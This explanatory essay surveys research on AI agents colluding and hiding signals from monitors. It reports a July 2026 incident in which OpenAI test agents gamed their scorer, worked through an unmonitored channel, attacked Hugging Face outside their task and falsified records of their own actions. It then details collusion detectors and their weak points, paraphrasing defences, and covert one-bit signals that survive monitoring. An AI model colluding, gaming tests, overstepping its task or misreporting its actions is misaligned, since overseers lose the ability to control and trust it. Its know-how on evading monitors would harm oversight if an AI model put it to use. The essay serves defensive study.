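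The developer can also test the student, if the test resembles the training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's standard instructions. The student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The wording of the question also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story.

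Feng and colleagues showed that a student can acquire its teacher's preference when all its weights are trained, but that this takes more data than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In Feng and colleagues' tests, with about 26,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA set. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. A developer who tests a dataset on a small sample could therefore see no effect and still pass on the trait in the full training run.

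## Can collusion be detected when the transcript looks normal?

Collusion is coordination between agents toward a goal that whoever they work for has not allowed. A model can pass a trait to another model without coordinating, but collusion usually requires messages that a monitor could read. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents colluded in mostly readable messages, but they sent them through a channel that nobody was monitoring.

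### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running tests in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity task. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings in August, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The fullest account of the messages is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one works at Redwood Research. They trace the collusion to tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. The agents worked together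 on ways to fool the automated scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

Most messages were in terse English with underscores between the words, and simple text patterns were enough to sort them into categories such as questions, results and shared ideas. The agents sent files in encoded pieces, but they used a standard encoding, and the investigators recovered 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Some agents signed their messages cryptographically, which proved who wrote them but didn't hide their content. The agents were just as open in their written reasoning, where many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined the attack anyway.

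Shared context still helped the agents communicate. They often seemed to understand messages that contained too little information for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. The investigators found many entries hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding material. But a monitor could have raised an alarm without understanding the details, because agents that were supposed to be isolated were posting another company's login credentials and discussing how to cheat.

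The failure was therefore an unwatched channel, which is a different problem from a watched channel whose messages the monitor misreads. The Americans of 1941 were listening to the right broadcasts and mistook a forecast for a signal. A better reader would have helped them, but it would not have helped OpenAI until somebody pointed it at the channel. Side effects can reveal such a channel. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage in the internal system they were using, and OpenAI investigated, replaced the system and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating through the new one. (Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked as intended was outside the scope of the METR investigation.)

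The transcripts were also hard to review because there was so much text, even when it was legible. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Cotra told reporters that the team did not think the model had deceived them but could not confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A monitor built on the same model as the agents may follow their shorthand better than a person can, but it may also share their inclinations. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, since about 7% contained small tests in which an agent had falsified the record of its own actions.

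### Three sets of scenarios

An operator who watches every channel may still misread the messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, study this problem with a set of test scenarios called NARCBench and a detection framework called HELIOS. They define collusion more narrowly than usual, requiring that the members of a group communicate, if only by observing one another's actions, and that each then do something the operator considers harmful. Under this definition, two copies of a model that independently settle on the same harmful choice are coordinating but not colluding.

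Every scenario in the main experiments has four agents. In a colluding run, two of them receive secret instructions and talk privately before the group starts work. The operator sees only the group's conversation. In a control run, all four are honest.

The first set, NARCBench-Core, has 50 committee decisions in 17 fields such as medicine, insurance and the military. In one, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver, and two members secretly favor the patient backed by the hospital's largest donor. The committee talks for three rounds and votes. Some colluders ignored their instructions, so the researchers kept only the colluding runs in which both voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination. That left 36 to train on, along with 50 controls.

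NARCBench-Transfer tests whether a detector trained on committees works in other settings. It has six kinds of workplace task: reviewing code, recommending stocks, releasing software, editing a knowledge base, writing a research report and covering a news story. Each task has six versions, and each version has a colluding run and a control run, for 72 runs in total. Here the colluders do speak and act differently from honest agents. For example, two journalists may each nudge a story in the same direction, though any single change would be defensible.

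Only NARCBench-Stego contains covert signals in the full sense. Four agents play blackjack and chat at the table. In a colluding game, one player counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when the odds favor a large bet. Each pair agrees on its own code in private before the game, so no phrase has a fixed meaning across games. There are 20 colluding games and 20 honest ones.

Rose and colleagues ran these scenarios on four models with downloadable weights: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason like its R1 model. All four are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

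### What transcript monitors caught

The researchers had several AI models read the table talk from the blackjack games and decide whether each game was suspicious. They varied what they told the models beforehand.

| Monitor | Guidance | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Look for anything suspicious | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card-counting teams | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
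| Qwen3-32B | Description and blackjack examples | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Committee examples | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Look for anything suspicious | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Look for anything suspicious | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card-counting teams | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and blackjack examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
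| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When told only to look for anything suspicious, none of the monitors could separate colluding games from honest ones. Qwen flagged almost no games. Gemma and Claude flagged nearly all of them, including the honest ones, so their high detection rates were not useful.

Rose and colleagues consider the last row the fairest comparison with their probes, because the probes were also trained on committees and not on blackjack games. In that setup, Claude caught 11 of the 20 colluding games, with no false alarms.

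The row above it matters more for understanding the problem. Claude separated the games perfectly after seeing examples of card counting, although those examples used different codes. So the table talk did contain evidence of the signals, and the colluders had not come close to the perfect concealment that a one-time pad and careful matching to innocent text would give. The transcripts looked normal only to a reader who did not know what to look for. Xu found the same thing with leaked customer details, which models caught far more often when told what to check. (Twenty honest games are too few to establish a low false positive rate, though.)

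A defender seldom has examples of the kind of collusion they need to detect. A monitor set up to detect card counting would not be equipped to detect two agents slanting a research report.

The bets also provided evidence of collusion. In colluding games, the partner's bets had an average correlation of +0.42 with the state of the cards, while the average for every other group of players was close to zero. A casino could calculate this without understanding the conversation. One game is too short to prove much, because a player who bets at random over eight hands will show a correlation above +0.5 roughly one time in ten. But an average of +0.42 over 20 games is very unlikely to be luck, so a casino that followed the same player for long enough could become confident that the player was colluding. Some pairs colluded badly. In one game the correlation was −0.88, and the researchers confirmed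 by hand that the players were still attempting their scheme. NARCBench therefore tests whether a detector can spot attempted collusion, whether or not it succeeds.

### How a probe scores one agent

The probes are the kind Anthropic used to detect triggered prompts in sleeper agents. Rose and colleagues trained one probe per model on the committee runs.

1. They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model.
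2. They labeled each set of activations "colluder" or "honest", using only runs that contained both, and balanced the numbers of each.
3. They rescaled the activations so that every component had the same average and spread.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weighting of the components that best separates the two labels.

These weightings form a direction *d* in the space of possible activations. An agent *j* with rescaled activations *z*<sub>j</sub> then gets the score

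*s*<sub>j</sub> = *z*<sub>j</sub> · *d*,

which is higher the further its activations lie toward the colluders' side. With only two components, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (1, 2) would give a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The real models have thousands of components, but the calculation is the same.

### Combining scores from a group

One agent's score may be weak evidence, because an honest agent can score high by chance or because it argues forcefully. HELIOS therefore combines the probe readings from the whole group. Rose and colleagues compare five ways of doing so.

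Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group. Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest:

*S*<sub>split</sub> = ½(*s*<sub>[1]</sub> + *s*<sub>[2]</sub>) − ½(*s*<sub>[3]</sub> + *s*<sub>[4]</sub>),

where *s*<sub>[1]</sub> is the highest score and *s*<sub>[4]</sub> the lowest. Suppose two colluders score 2.1 and 1.7 and two honest agents score 0.3 and −0.1. The peak is 2.1 and the split is 1.8. Now suppose that an unusual topic pushes four honest agents up to 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8. The peak is still 2.1, but the split falls to 0.2, so Deception Split would not raise a false alarm. The price is that it assumes the defender knows how many agents are colluding.

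The Asymmetry Probe trains another classifier on the split and the average, range and variance of the scores. Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' full activations in order from the highest-scoring agent to the lowest, compresses the result and trains a classifier on it. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity between every pair of agents' activations. The reasoning is that sending or decoding a covert signal changes how an agent processes the same conversation.

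### Why no test is known to be best

If a defender knew exactly which agents might be colluding and how their scores would change, there would be a best test. For each set of scores *x*, the defender would calculate the likelihood ratio

Λ(*x*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*),

the probability of those scores under collusion divided by their probability under honesty, and raise an alarm when it was high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, proves that no other test with the same false positive rate catches more collusion.

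But the defender usually doesn't know who is colluding. A group of *n* agents contains 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and more than a million for 20. Each subgroup has its own likelihood ratio, and the best test for one may be poor for another. The defender can use the largest ratio or an average, but neither is guaranteed to be best. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split both amount to using the largest ratio, under different assumptions about how collusion affects the scores. Both also assume that the agents' scores are independent, which Rose and colleagues concede is not generally true.

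They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that a monitor observes over many rounds. Suppose, for example, that an honest agent's score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One colluder behaves honestly in 99 rounds and colludes in one, which raises that round's score by 5. Another colludes a little in all 100 rounds, which raises each score by 0.5. The monitor can test either the highest score or the total, with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

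| Pattern of collusion | Caught by the highest score | Caught by the total |
|---|---|---|
| One round, raised by 5 | 90% | 3% |
| All 100 rounds, raised by 0.5 | 6% | over 99% |

Each test is excellent in one case and almost useless in the other. The same problem arises across a group, where one agent may stand out sharply or many may each differ slightly. Rose and colleagues say that nobody has shown that a single best test exists for an unknown subgroup, and that it probably doesn't, but they do not prove that it is impossible.

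### How well the probes did

On the blackjack games, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, even though the probes were trained only on data from committees.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
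| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The headline figure depends on picking the best method for each model after seeing the results, but a defender has to choose beforehand. Using one method for all four models would have given an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the method. Deception Split would have done worse than guessing on GPT-OSS. The choice hardly mattered for Qwen and Llama, and those results are impressive.

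Collusion was harder to detect in the workplace tasks. The best average AUROC was 0.93 for Llama, 0.88 for Qwen, 0.86 for DeepSeek and 0.72 for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figure covers only three kinds of task, because no attempt at collusion in the others passed the researchers' checks. For Qwen, Activation Alignment was perfect at blackjack but scored 0.48 on the workplace tasks. In one kind of task on GPT-OSS, Peak Suspicion scored 0.12, so it usually ranked honest groups as more suspicious than colluding ones.

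Covert signals were easier to detect than open argument. Rose and colleagues conclude that hidden signaling changes the activations more. This may be right, but there is also a less interesting explanation.

### Collusion or different instructions?

The colluders' secret instructions were still in their context windows when the researchers recorded their activations, so a probe could be detecting that an agent has instructions to deceive, or just that its instructions differ from everyone else's. As precautions, the researchers varied the wording of the scenarios, gave some honest agents forceful personalities, and made the final question identical for all four agents. They also trained a control probe to tell one random half of the honest agents from the other, and it did no better than chance.

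That control shows the procedure doesn't find differences where there are none. It can't separate collusion from a difference in instructions, because both sides of the comparison were honest agents with honest instructions. The concern is greatest for Activation Alignment at blackjack. In an honest game all four agents are ordinary players, while in a colluding game two of them have long special instructions, which could make the group's activations less alike even if nobody sent a signal. An honest game in which two players have an unusual but harmless private task would be a useful further control.

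Detecting secret instructions would still be useful, since a person who wants agents to collude may well instruct them to. But nobody told the agents in the July incident to work together against OpenAI, so Rose and colleagues tested their probes on collusion that arose without instructions.

In the larger experiment, which used a setting from Shi and colleagues, pairs of agents checked each other's work over ten rounds. A bug prevented them from sending enough text for a proper check, and some approved the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods performed at chance. A transcript monitor would also have had little evidence to use, since agents stated the collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

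Probably not all of this was collusion. An agent that approves work it can't check may be careless, and Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell deliberate collusion from poor judgment. They also counted a round as collusion if at least one agent was colluding, though their definition requires two. The modest scores could mean that the probes miss real collusion, or that much of what they failed to flag wasn't collusion.

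A smaller experiment imitated part of the July incident by letting agents find a request for help on a shared message board. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four cases are far too few to measure a detector's performance. The researchers had also trained the probes on a different model, whose activations may not match those of the tested model.

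### From a ranking to an alarm

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. On Llama's workplace tasks, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false positive rate of 1%. This result is uncertain because there were 36 control runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of nearly 3%. Where collusion is rare, most alarms can be false even at a false positive rate of 1%.

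The threshold may also stop working when agents know they are being monitored. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up by Das and colleagues (2026), which found that probes trained on the committee runs still ranked colluders well when the agents knew about the monitoring, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. This can happen if knowing about the monitoring lowers every agent's score. Suppose colluders normally score 2.5, honest agents score 0.5, and the alarm sounds at 2. If every score drops by 1, the colluders still rank first, so the AUROC is unchanged, but none of them sets off the alarm. In a small test of their own, Rose and colleagues told Qwen agents that they were under evaluation. The agents still colluded, and Deception Split's average AUROC on the workplace and blackjack scenarios fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Neither test involved agents trained against the probe.

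Larger groups make detection harder in some settings. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, Deception Split fell from 0.88 to 0.58 on the workplace tasks when two of the eight were colluding, though all five methods still detected collusion almost perfectly in blackjack. The July incident involved more than a thousand agents, and a defender wouldn't know how many agents in such a group were colluding.

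HELIOS includes a method for accumulating evidence over many rounds when a single reading is weak. The monitor starts with a total of 1. After each round it multiplies the total by a number, calculated from the group's combined score, that averages no more than 1 when the agents are honest. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest group's total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the total reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. If collusion multiplied the total by 1.5 in every round, the alarm would take 12 rounds. The guarantee holds only if the monitor knows how honest agents score in that setting. Rose and colleagues describe the method but leave testing it to later work.

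### Who can use these probes

A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs the agents' activations. *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, an article from the lead researchers' department at the University of Oxford, notes that developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone running a model with downloadable weights. A company that pays to use another company's model over the internet normally sees only text, so the provider would have to run the probes. If agents from several providers work together, no single provider can see every agent's activations, which all five methods need.

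Rose and colleagues recommend probes as a complement to reading transcripts, which seems the right role for now. Probes are probably not reliable enough to be the main defense until a defender can tell in advance which method will suit a given model and where to set its threshold.

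## What does paraphrasing remove, and what survives it?

During the Second World War, British censors read the telegrams that passed between Britain and other countries. They let most through as written, but if a telegram seemed a minor risk, they paraphrased it before sending it on, as Irving describes in *Censorship* (2024). Paraphrasing keeps a message's ordinary meaning but changes its wording, so it can disrupt a code that the censor doesn't know is there.

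A passive monitor can only pass or block a message, so it has to decide whether the message is a signal. An active monitor can also alter messages, including innocent ones. Anderson and Petitcolas mention postal censors who moved the hands of watches in shipments, in case the times meant something, and deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters. Moving the hands made no difference to buyers, who set a new watch anyway, but deleting the X's removed something the reader would have wanted.

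A censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which seems to keep the whole meaning. The receiver then asked whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that the exact word mattered. If so, the rewording spoiled the signal and also led the receiver to reveal that there was one.

### Counting the bits

Suppose an AI agent writes a short report for another agent. In ten places it can use either of two equally natural words. The report also contains four true facts, and the agent can put any one of them first, with the other three following in a set order. That allows 2¹⁰ × 4 = 4,096 versions of the report. If the two agents had already agreed on a meaning for each version, the choice of version could convey log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits.

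| Treatment of the report | Versions the receiver can tell apart | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered as written | 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Perfect rewording | 4 | 2 bits |
| Perfect rewording and a fixed order of facts | 1 | 0 bits |

Perfect paraphrasing turns any two reports that differ only in wording into the same text. It removes the ten bits carried by word choice but leaves the two bits carried by the choice of opening fact, because which fact comes first is part of the report's content. Since paraphrasing changes only the wording, any other signal in the choice of content also survives, such as a choice about which facts to include.

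No ordinary paraphraser is perfect in this sense, because it starts from the original text and keeps some of its words. Suppose the receiver can still read each word choice correctly with probability *p*, and that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Each choice then has a capacity of

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. If *p* is 0.9, that is 0.53 bits, so the ten choices together still carry 5.3 bits. If *p* is 0.6, they carry only 0.3 bits. Even that can be enough in a long text. A sender who repeats a single yes or no in all ten places gets it through about 73% of the time, and in a hundred such places about 98% of the time.

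*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system meant to get closer to perfect rewording. The system replaces each word in a group of synonyms with one standard choice, and it also standardizes contractions and active and passive sentences. A language model then rephrases whatever is left. Standardizing removes all the information carried by the choice of words it covers, but it covers only words that have been listed in advance.

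### Why one bit can be enough

Two bits per report would be little use for stealing data, since a 256-bit cryptographic key would take 128 reports. But if two parties have already agreed on the whole plan elsewhere, the message only has to mean "go". Choosing among *N* prearranged plans takes log₂ *N* bits however long the plans are, so one bit is enough to choose between acting and waiting. Tokyo's weather forecasts worked this way, because the set-up message already contained the order to burn the codebooks.

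No monitor can reduce the channel's capacity to zero if an agent is free to stay silent, because, as Metere notes, the agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it. The system's stated aim is therefore to make the channel too slow to be useful for stealing a key or a customer record. That is a sensible target for preventing theft, but it offers little protection against a prearranged one-bit signal such as "go".

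An active monitor has a better chance if the parties still have to make their agreement inside the monitored channel. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, consider a hidden exchange that no secret key protects, such as an attempt to set up a key. They prove that the number of errors a monitor needs to introduce to derail the exchange grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent material that hides it. If 100 changes are enough in a cover of 10,000 symbols, about 1,000 are enough in a cover of a million, so the share the monitor has to change falls from 1% to 0.1%. Spreading the message over more material therefore makes it less robust. The law holds even if the monitor can only add errors at random.

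This result does not apply when the sender and receiver share a key in advance, so it does not help against an agreement made elsewhere. It also does not translate neatly into a guarantee about AI agents. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting messages disrupted an established channel, but rewriting them from the first exchange did not stop new channels from forming.

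### Six signals in loan summaries

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of what real paraphrasers remove in an appendix to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for two tasks. In the first, it read a loan application and wrote a summary that covertly marked the applicant as English or Welsh. In the second, it saw only the summary and decided whether to accept the application.

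The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. A model that did much better than 70% was therefore getting the nationality from the summary.

They repeated this with two signals in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the content. The original Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each of the six signals, under two sets of instructions. The mild instructions, adapted from ones used at Anthropic, were to keep every detail and not shorten the text. The aggressive instructions were to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning.

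| Where the signal was | Original summary | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting: style of headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting: style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording: one of two near-synonyms | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording: active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content: which risks it discussed | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Content: a favorable or unfavorable reading of the facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

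The figures are the share of correct decisions, and guessing would give 50%. The mild paraphrase fully removed only the signal in active and passive sentences. The four signals in formatting or wording were easy to destroy because each depended on one feature with no backup, but the mild paraphraser didn't change enough to fully remove the others. Between 27% and 54% of the two-word sequences in its output were new, compared with 68% to 84% for the aggressive one.

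The 38% accuracy for near-synonyms is odd. A receiver that is wrong 62% of the time on a yes-or-no decision could do the opposite and be right 62% of the time, so the aggressive paraphrase may have partly reversed the signal without fully erasing it.

Both content signals survived, although the aggressive paraphraser replaced most of the wording around them. Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning, and a paraphrase that does so must also preserve any signal that is part of the meaning.

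A content signal is also more exposed because a monitor with the source document can check it. In the first content test, the summaries of Welsh applicants included complaints about missing information on credit history and collateral, which the applications had never covered. A monitor that compared each summary with its application could have noticed this. The signal in the second test would be harder to catch, because the same degree can plausibly count as a sign of earning potential or of being overqualified.

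The researchers planted all six signals by training on clear examples. They accept that a signal that develops on its own could be noisier and easier for a paraphraser to degrade. Loan summaries also leave a lot of choice about what to mention. The experiments show that paraphrasing can fail badly, but not how often it would fail against signals that arise in ordinary use.

### Paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning

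These results matter for a test Anthropic has used to check whether a model hides useful information in its written reasoning. The testers collect correct reasoning from a model trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and have another model paraphrase it. They then fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording contained a hidden signal that helped solve the problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

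Anwar and colleagues object that either result has two explanations. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no signal, or the paraphraser may have preserved it, so the second copy learned it too. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a signal or ordinary information that the model needed. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the method that both results are difficult to interpret.

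The objection is sound, but I would keep the test, because finding no difference is still evidence against any kind of signal that the paraphraser is known to destroy.

Testers can find out which kinds those are by planting known signals first, as the loan experiment did. The original test also used mathematical reasoning, which leaves fewer choices of content than a loan summary, although the model still chooses which approach to try first.

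A paraphraser can also be trained to make a hidden signal readable. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a model that tracked coin flips with codewords for heads and tails. They trained a small paraphraser to reduce the "steganographic gap", their term for the extra benefit that a reader with the code gets from the text, and penalized it if the first model's answers changed. The paraphraser learned to make the reasoning useful to a reader without the code, and the first model could still use it. A paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward did not make the reasoning useful to that reader. Training requires a model that understands the code, so a defender needs access to the suspect model.

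### What rewriting costs

In the loan experiment, an AI judge compared 600 summaries with their paraphrases and found damaged content in about 3% of the mild paraphrases and 16% of the aggressive ones. Some paraphrases lost precision, such as one that changed $11,457 to "more than $11,000". Others introduced errors. One changed annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the number, which made them twelve times too high, and another changed 12 years to a decade and a half.

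The researchers also paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no signal and gave them to a model trained on ordinary summaries. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered the model's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but it made the model approve more applications. The model accepted 74% of the applications it should have accepted, up from 71%, and rejected only 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%. The vaguer language had hidden high expenses and other reasons to refuse. A lender using this paraphraser as a security measure would have approved more bad loans.

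Rewriting can also create false evidence. In late 1944, British censorship flagged a telegram from London to Basel because it seemed to contain a coded message about a German town behind Allied lines. According to Irving, a censor's changes had accidentally arranged the telegram's vowels in a mathematical pattern. Defenders can avoid this mistake by keeping the original and running detectors on it, since the delivered text reflects the paraphraser's habits as well as the sender's. A paraphrasing model can also add a trait of its own to training data, as the dolphin experiment showed.

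An active monitor must compromise on a level of fidelity that users will still accept but that destroys the covert signal. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls this level minimal requisite fidelity. Some changes, such as deleting invisible characters, remove nothing a reader needs. Metere puts these first and applies them from the first day, but starts the stages that lose information in a trial mode that only records what they would have done.

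### Rewriting only the suspicious messages

Rewriting does damage, so a defender may prefer to rewrite only the messages a detector flags. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested this on 104 answers written by two small language models. They made a second version of each answer with a few bits hidden in its word choices, and ran both versions through a detector and a rewriting model.

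| When the rewriter ran | Hidden messages stopped | Clean answers altered |
|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flagged the answer | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flagged the answer | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriter worked almost perfectly, but the detector rarely triggered it at the cautious setting. The detector's AUROC for these signals was only 0.73, so a threshold strict enough to leave clean answers unchanged also left nearly all the hidden messages unchanged. The cautious setting did better against a second kind of signal that affected nearly every word. It prevented the receiver from recovering the complete message in 51 of 104 cases, though part of the message may sometimes have got through.

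An active monitor's main advantage is that it can disrupt a signal without recognizing it. Using a detector to choose which messages to rewrite loses most of that advantage. That may be acceptable for low-stakes messages, but where a single signal could do serious harm, the defender would do better to rewrite everything and accept the errors this introduces, or to stop using free text.

### Fixed fields

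The British Army restricted free text in November 1914, when it introduced the Field Service Postcard. Soldiers struck out the printed sentences they didn't want, and a card with anything written in the margins would be destroyed. Ransom Center Magazine's *Postcards from France* (2012) reports that the poet Wilfred Owen could still tell his mother he was moving up to the front line by striking out "I am being sent down to base" twice, a sign the two had agreed on.

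A clerk could have removed this signal by copying every card onto a fresh one with single lines, and families would still have received the same news. But in October 1918 Owen wrote that he did not want to send field cards in case his mother took them to mean he was at the front. Sending a card instead of a letter had become a possible signal, which no rule about marking the cards could have removed.

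Active monitoring is easier with fixed formats because the formats' designers know which differences matter. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* that a monitor can completely eliminate certain covert channels in structured network traffic, whose rules are well known. With unstructured material, the monitor is limited to changes that people won't notice.

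The same reasoning applies to messages between agents. Suppose a planning agent must state a tool, a priority and a decision. If the three fields can come in any order, the order alone can carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a program that removes those bits by accepting only one order and one name for each tool. But if the agent can choose among *M* equally acceptable plans, the choice can still carry log₂ *M* bits, or 3 bits for eight plans. Removing these bits requires a rule that determines which plan the agent must choose, and a way to check that the agent followed it. In Tailor's strictest setting, with a cryptographic proof for every message, the median turn took 27.5 seconds.

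*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, recommends fixed templates and lists of permitted values for highly sensitive work. It aims to make covert channels narrow enough for a defender to measure and monitor, but does not promise to eliminate them. It counts the choice among legitimate summaries as a channel that remains.

Fixed fields lose more than a paraphrase does when something unexpected happens. The Field Service Postcard had no sentence a soldier could use to say he had lost a limb. An agent that can only fill in fields for a tool, a priority and a decision could not report that the task looked dangerous. If the agent could write freely, even a clumsy paraphrase of its message would probably keep the warning.

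## What does it show to give the same message to a reader without the shared context?

Besides paraphrasing a message, a defender can give it unchanged to a reader who lacks the shared context. In 1941, a Japanese diplomat who heard "west wind clear" was supposed to act on it. An equally fluent listener who had never seen the list of code phrases would have heard a weather forecast and carried on as before. Anyone watching both could have learned from the difference in their behavior that the phrase was a signal, without breaking a cipher.

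A content monitor has to decide whether a text looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues, who ran the loan-summary experiments, propose asking instead whether the message helps its particular receiver more than it should. They reason that people and models hide information for a purpose, so a signal that matters should affect what the receiver does, just as prisoners who plan an escape eventually try to escape.

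For this test, the defender needs a sentinel, a trusted reader about as capable as the receiver but without the shared context. The sentinel and the receiver attempt the same task with and without the message, and the defender compares how much the message helped each.

### The steganographic gap

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer a yes-or-no question, and both are right 50% of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%, gains of 40 and 10 percentage points. The steganographic gap is the difference between these gains, 30 points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives 0.75, so the sentinel missed three quarters of the information that the receiver could use.

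In general, let *U*(*Y*|*X*) be the best average score a reader can get when working out *Y* from the task materials *X*, and let *U*(*Y*|*X*,*Z*) be the best score when the reader also has the message *Z*. The information a reader can use is

*I* = *U*(*Y*|*X*,*Z*) − *U*(*Y*|*X*),

and the gap is

Δ = *I*<sub>receiver</sub> − *I*<sub>sentinel</sub>.

The normalized gap is Δ/*I*<sub>receiver</sub>, which was 0.75 in the example.

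The coin toss from Alice's letters shows why this is attractive. Bob, who remembers the toss, goes from 50% to 100% when he reads a closing, while a sentinel who doesn't know its result stays at 50%. The gap is 50 points and the normalized gap is 1. The defender also needs no sample of innocent letters. That matters for the written reasoning of AI models, because nobody has a sample of that reasoning that is certain to be innocent.

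Anwar and colleagues prove that the older statistical approach is a special case. Suppose half the messages carry a signal, the task is to tell which ones do, and the receiver always knows. The normalized gap is then 1 − *TV*, where *TV* is the total variation distance between innocent and signal-bearing messages. If innocent writers choose "best wishes" 56% of the time and signallers 50%, *TV* is 0.06. Reading one letter improves the sentinel's accuracy over guessing by 3 percentage points and the receiver's by 50, so the normalized gap is 0.94.

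The size of the gap depends much more on how useful the hidden information is than on how much of it there is. One bit that settles a decision can produce a large gap. A watermark, which a company hides in its model's text to identify the source, produces no gap if the source is irrelevant to the task. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it usually is for a defender worried about harm.

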